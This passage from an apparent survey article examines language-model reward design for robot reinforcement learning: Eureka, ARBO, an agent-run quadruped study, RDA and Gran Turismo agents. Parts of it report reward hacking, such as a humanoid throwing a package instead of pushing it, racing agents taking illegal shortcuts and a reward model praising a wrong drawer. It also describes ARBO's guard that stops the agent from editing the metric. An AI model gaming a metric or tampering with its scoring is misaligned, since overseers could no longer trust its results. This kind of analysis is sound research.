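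| Measure | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 |
| Episode length in steps | 32 | 136 |

The model classed the posture term as having little effect because it stayed flat. It rebalanced the two terms and added one for energy use, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

Deleting "track_reward" was safe because an agent learns nothing from a term that is zero on every step. The posture term, though flat, acted as a survival bonus because the humanoid received about 3.27 on every step until it fell. This bonus made up about three-quarters of the reward at the first checkpoint, and it may have helped the humanoid stay up long enough to learn to run.

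The higher score doesn't show whether the posture term mattered, because the new version changed two things at once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes quick checks for faults in rewards written by language models and stresses that these checks need controls.

### An agent that reads the whole record

Eureka passes only the best reward from each batch to the next round. Later systems keep more candidates but still use fixed rules to choose which ones go into the model's prompt. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined a tree search for a reward that would teach two robot hands to close a door. Of its 128 candidates, 79 per cent never appeared in a later prompt. Across seven tasks, 77 per cent of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in a later prompt. Training with each candidate that ran took between 9 minutes and more than two hours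 on average, depending on the task.

Their own system, ARBO, keeps the code, score, term-by-term curves and error messages of every past candidate reward in a folder. An AI agent searches these files with ordinary programming tools, writes down its diagnosis and a hypothesis for each new candidate, and submits a batch of candidates. A separate program runs the training and scores each candidate. The agent cannot run that program or change its records, and it is told that the task metric is "never yours to edit".

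The agent tries new designs on a fixed schedule. It starts with five rounds of new designs and then refines the best one. If 20 rounds pass without an improvement, it tries new designs for up to five more rounds.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other automated search methods, including Eureka, using the same language model and the same number of candidates:

| Domain | Task metric | Candidates | ARBO's result |
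|---|---|---|---|
| Two-handed manipulation, 10 tasks | Success rate | 128 | 29.9% above the others' average |
| Running a power grid for four weeks | Operating cost, including blackouts | 128 | 192.8% above the others' average |
| Walking robots, 4 tasks | Speed error and falls | 72 | Ahead early, with a smaller lead at the end |
| Traffic lights, 4 road networks | Average delay | 128 | About level |

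In manipulation, ARBO's average success rate was 0.918, against 0.707 for the other five methods together. Eureka, the strongest of the five, reached 0.792, so ARBO's relative lead over it was 16 per cent. The power-grid score runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for an operator that does nothing, so a percentage gain looks large whenever the other methods score close to zero. However, ARBO completed the most four-week scenarios, and four of the other five methods completed none.

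Each of the six methods also used a single training seed in its search, so each manipulation score is the best of up to 128 individual runs and probably includes some luck. Each domain had only one learning algorithm, so the rewards may be overfitted to it. ARBO's language model used about 177,000 input tokens per candidate, compared with 3,900 for Eureka, though training the policies takes most of the compute.

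The ablations support the idea that failed candidates are worth keeping. Li and colleagues weakened the system in seven ways and tested each version on one task from every domain. On average, these versions lost 29.6 per cent of ARBO's gain, ranging from 6.0 per cent on traffic to 57.7 per cent on the power grid. On every task, removing the full record of past candidates reduced the gain more than removing the agent's notes. On the power grid, an agent that only refined its best reward lost most of the gain, and so did a standard coding agent without ARBO's structure. With a language model that did not reason before answering, ARBO gained almost nothing.

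### Fourteen waves of quadruped experiments

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, gave an agent based on Claude the wider job of training a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed commands over rough ground. In more than 70 experiments, run in 14 waves, the agent read the logs, edited the rewards and terrain, started training runs and stopped those that hung. It chose most of the details, while a person set the broad direction, for example by telling it to tune two training methods or consult published reference code.

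These were the main reward changes:

| Wave | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Softer penalties, such as −1 instead of −5 for tilting | Better exploration |
| 7 | Harsh penalties, including −10 for tilt and height | Every episode ended with the body touching the ground |
| 8 | Moderate penalties, stronger rewards for gait and speed | Speed error of 0.29 |
| 9 | Weight on matching the commanded speed raised to 7 | 0.27 |
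| 10 | Gait weight cut from 1.0 to 0.5 | 0.271 |
| 11 | The same gait weight, with −10 for tilt and height | 0.266 |
| 12 | Penalty on uneven foot timing raised from −4 to −6 | 0.263 |
| 13 | Weight on matching the commanded speed raised to 8 | 0.282 |
| 14 | Torque penalty doubled, or a symmetry term added | Unstable training |

The seventh and eleventh waves both used penalties of −10 for tilt and height. Training collapsed in the seventh, while in the eleventh the robot did better than ever before. By the eleventh wave, the reward for following commands was larger and the penalty on contact forces had been cut to a tenth, so the agent could not have judged the tilt and height penalties from the seventh wave alone. Raising them to −12 made training fail again.

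Khandelwal and Gupta credit the weaker gait reward with improving speed tracking, but the error was 0.27 before the change and 0.271 after it. They also report reproducing their best result five times. The repeats they list have exactly the same reward and speed error, which suggests they used the same random seed. If so, the repeats don't show how much the result varies by chance, and a drop from 0.266 to 0.263 may mean very little.

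Mean reward is not a useful way to compare these runs, because their reward weights differ. The run in the thirteenth wave with a higher weight on speed had a mean reward of 174.1, compared with 153.4 for the best run, yet it followed commands less accurately. Khandelwal and Gupta note this problem and compare the later runs by speed error. The differing weights also undermine their figure of a 16-fold rise in reward between the first wave and the eighth.

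Some of the progress came from changes outside the reward. Boxes and stair-like shapes in the terrain seemed to make the simulator hang, so the agent switched to smoother ground. Robots trained with the second method never made progress across the terrain and survived most episodes by standing still. The agent did most of the routine work of revising the reward, but the study had no matching project led by a person, so it can't show whether the agent was faster or better than a human researcher.

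### What the task metric leaves out

Eureka and ARBO both keep whichever reward scores highest on the task metric. If that metric does not measure how a robot does its job, a careful policy and a reckless one can score the same. If the reckless one succeeds slightly more often, the search keeps the reward that produced it. The language model may add terms for careful behaviour because its training data describes such behaviour, but the search does not favour rewards that contain them, so unwanted behaviour can survive every round. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) adds that people still have to design the metric, which can be difficult.

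*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated humanoid was meant to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The benchmark counts any attempt that leaves the package within 10 centimetres of the target as a success. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead of pushing it.

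ARBO's safeguards don't solve this problem. Keeping the agent away from the scoring program stops it from tampering with the metric, but the metric still measures only what its designers included. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their text records would not show that a robot had earned a high score by moving unnaturally.

### Judging recorded behaviour

One reply is to have people watch the trained agent. Ma and colleagues used a person's written comments on Eureka's running humanoid to guide the next reward. They then showed 20 people videos of the resulting gait and the one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the gait trained with human comments, which looked steadier but was slightly slower, so a search based on speed alone would have rejected it.

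Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, uses a vision-language model to evaluate the trained behaviour. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks, such as placing both hands on the package. After training a policy, it gives the model images from several episodes and the values of the reward terms. The model scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and uses the explanations to revise it.

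In the package task, the robot leaned its torso on the box and pushed it under an early policy. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scored 0.8 and the other 0, the robot would get no reward for moving the box, even though the average contact score would be 0.4.

RDA reached full success on this task early in the search, when its score for following the instruction was 0.30 out of 1. By the end, that score had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Success alone could not have guided this improvement because it was already at its maximum.

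The analysis of recorded behaviour made most of the difference. Lee and colleagues started from Eureka and added RDA's parts one at a time, averaging the results for the package task and another in which a robot arm plugs in a charger:

| Version | Follows the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Training continues from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Analysis of recorded behaviour added | 0.82 | 0.83 |
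| Subtasks added (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In the charger task, this analysis also found an ordinary learning problem. The arm carried the charger to the socket and hovered there. Its reward for being close levelled off at about 0.72, and it never earned the bonus of 10 for success. RDA's revised reward gave less weight to holding the charger steady and added a term that rises sharply over the last centimetre. If the charger is perfectly aligned, this term is worth 0.74 per step at 1 centimetre from the goal and 1.21 at half a centimetre, which is close enough to count as success.

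However, another vision-language model scored how well the behaviour followed the instruction. GPT-5 guided the search and GPT-4.1 graded the results, so the two may miss the same errors, and Lee and colleagues report no human ratings. The search also selected for nearly the same thing the grader measured. Similarly, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o relied on the same kind of user approval as its new reward signal. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA followed instructions better than Eureka (0.70 against 0.47) but succeeded less often (0.42 against 0.52).

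A model judging behaviour can also miss errors. In *CriticHack*, a robot's reward model gave a nearly perfect score for opening the wrong drawer. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared a model's judgements with people's in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They wanted a racing agent that would win, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship, and they used no task metric during the search. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model compared every pair of agents, and one of the researchers commented on the winner.

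GPT-4.1 agreed with people who knew the game 74 per cent of the time, close to the 79 per cent at which those people agreed with one another. Agreement was 71 per cent with driving data alone and 63 per cent with video alone, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the driving data was more useful than the video. Newer models may be better at judging video.

The researchers ran each version of the search ten times. They then checked whether the final agents stayed within limits on time spent touching other cars and time spent off the course:

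| Version | Within the limits | Better than Sony's expert-designed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments seem to have done more than the model's comparisons to keep the agents within the rules. They also took little effort, since the person had to comment on only one agent per round. People also had to improve the final test. The researchers included time off the course in it because they had seen some agents take illegal shortcuts, which a limit on collisions alone would have missed.
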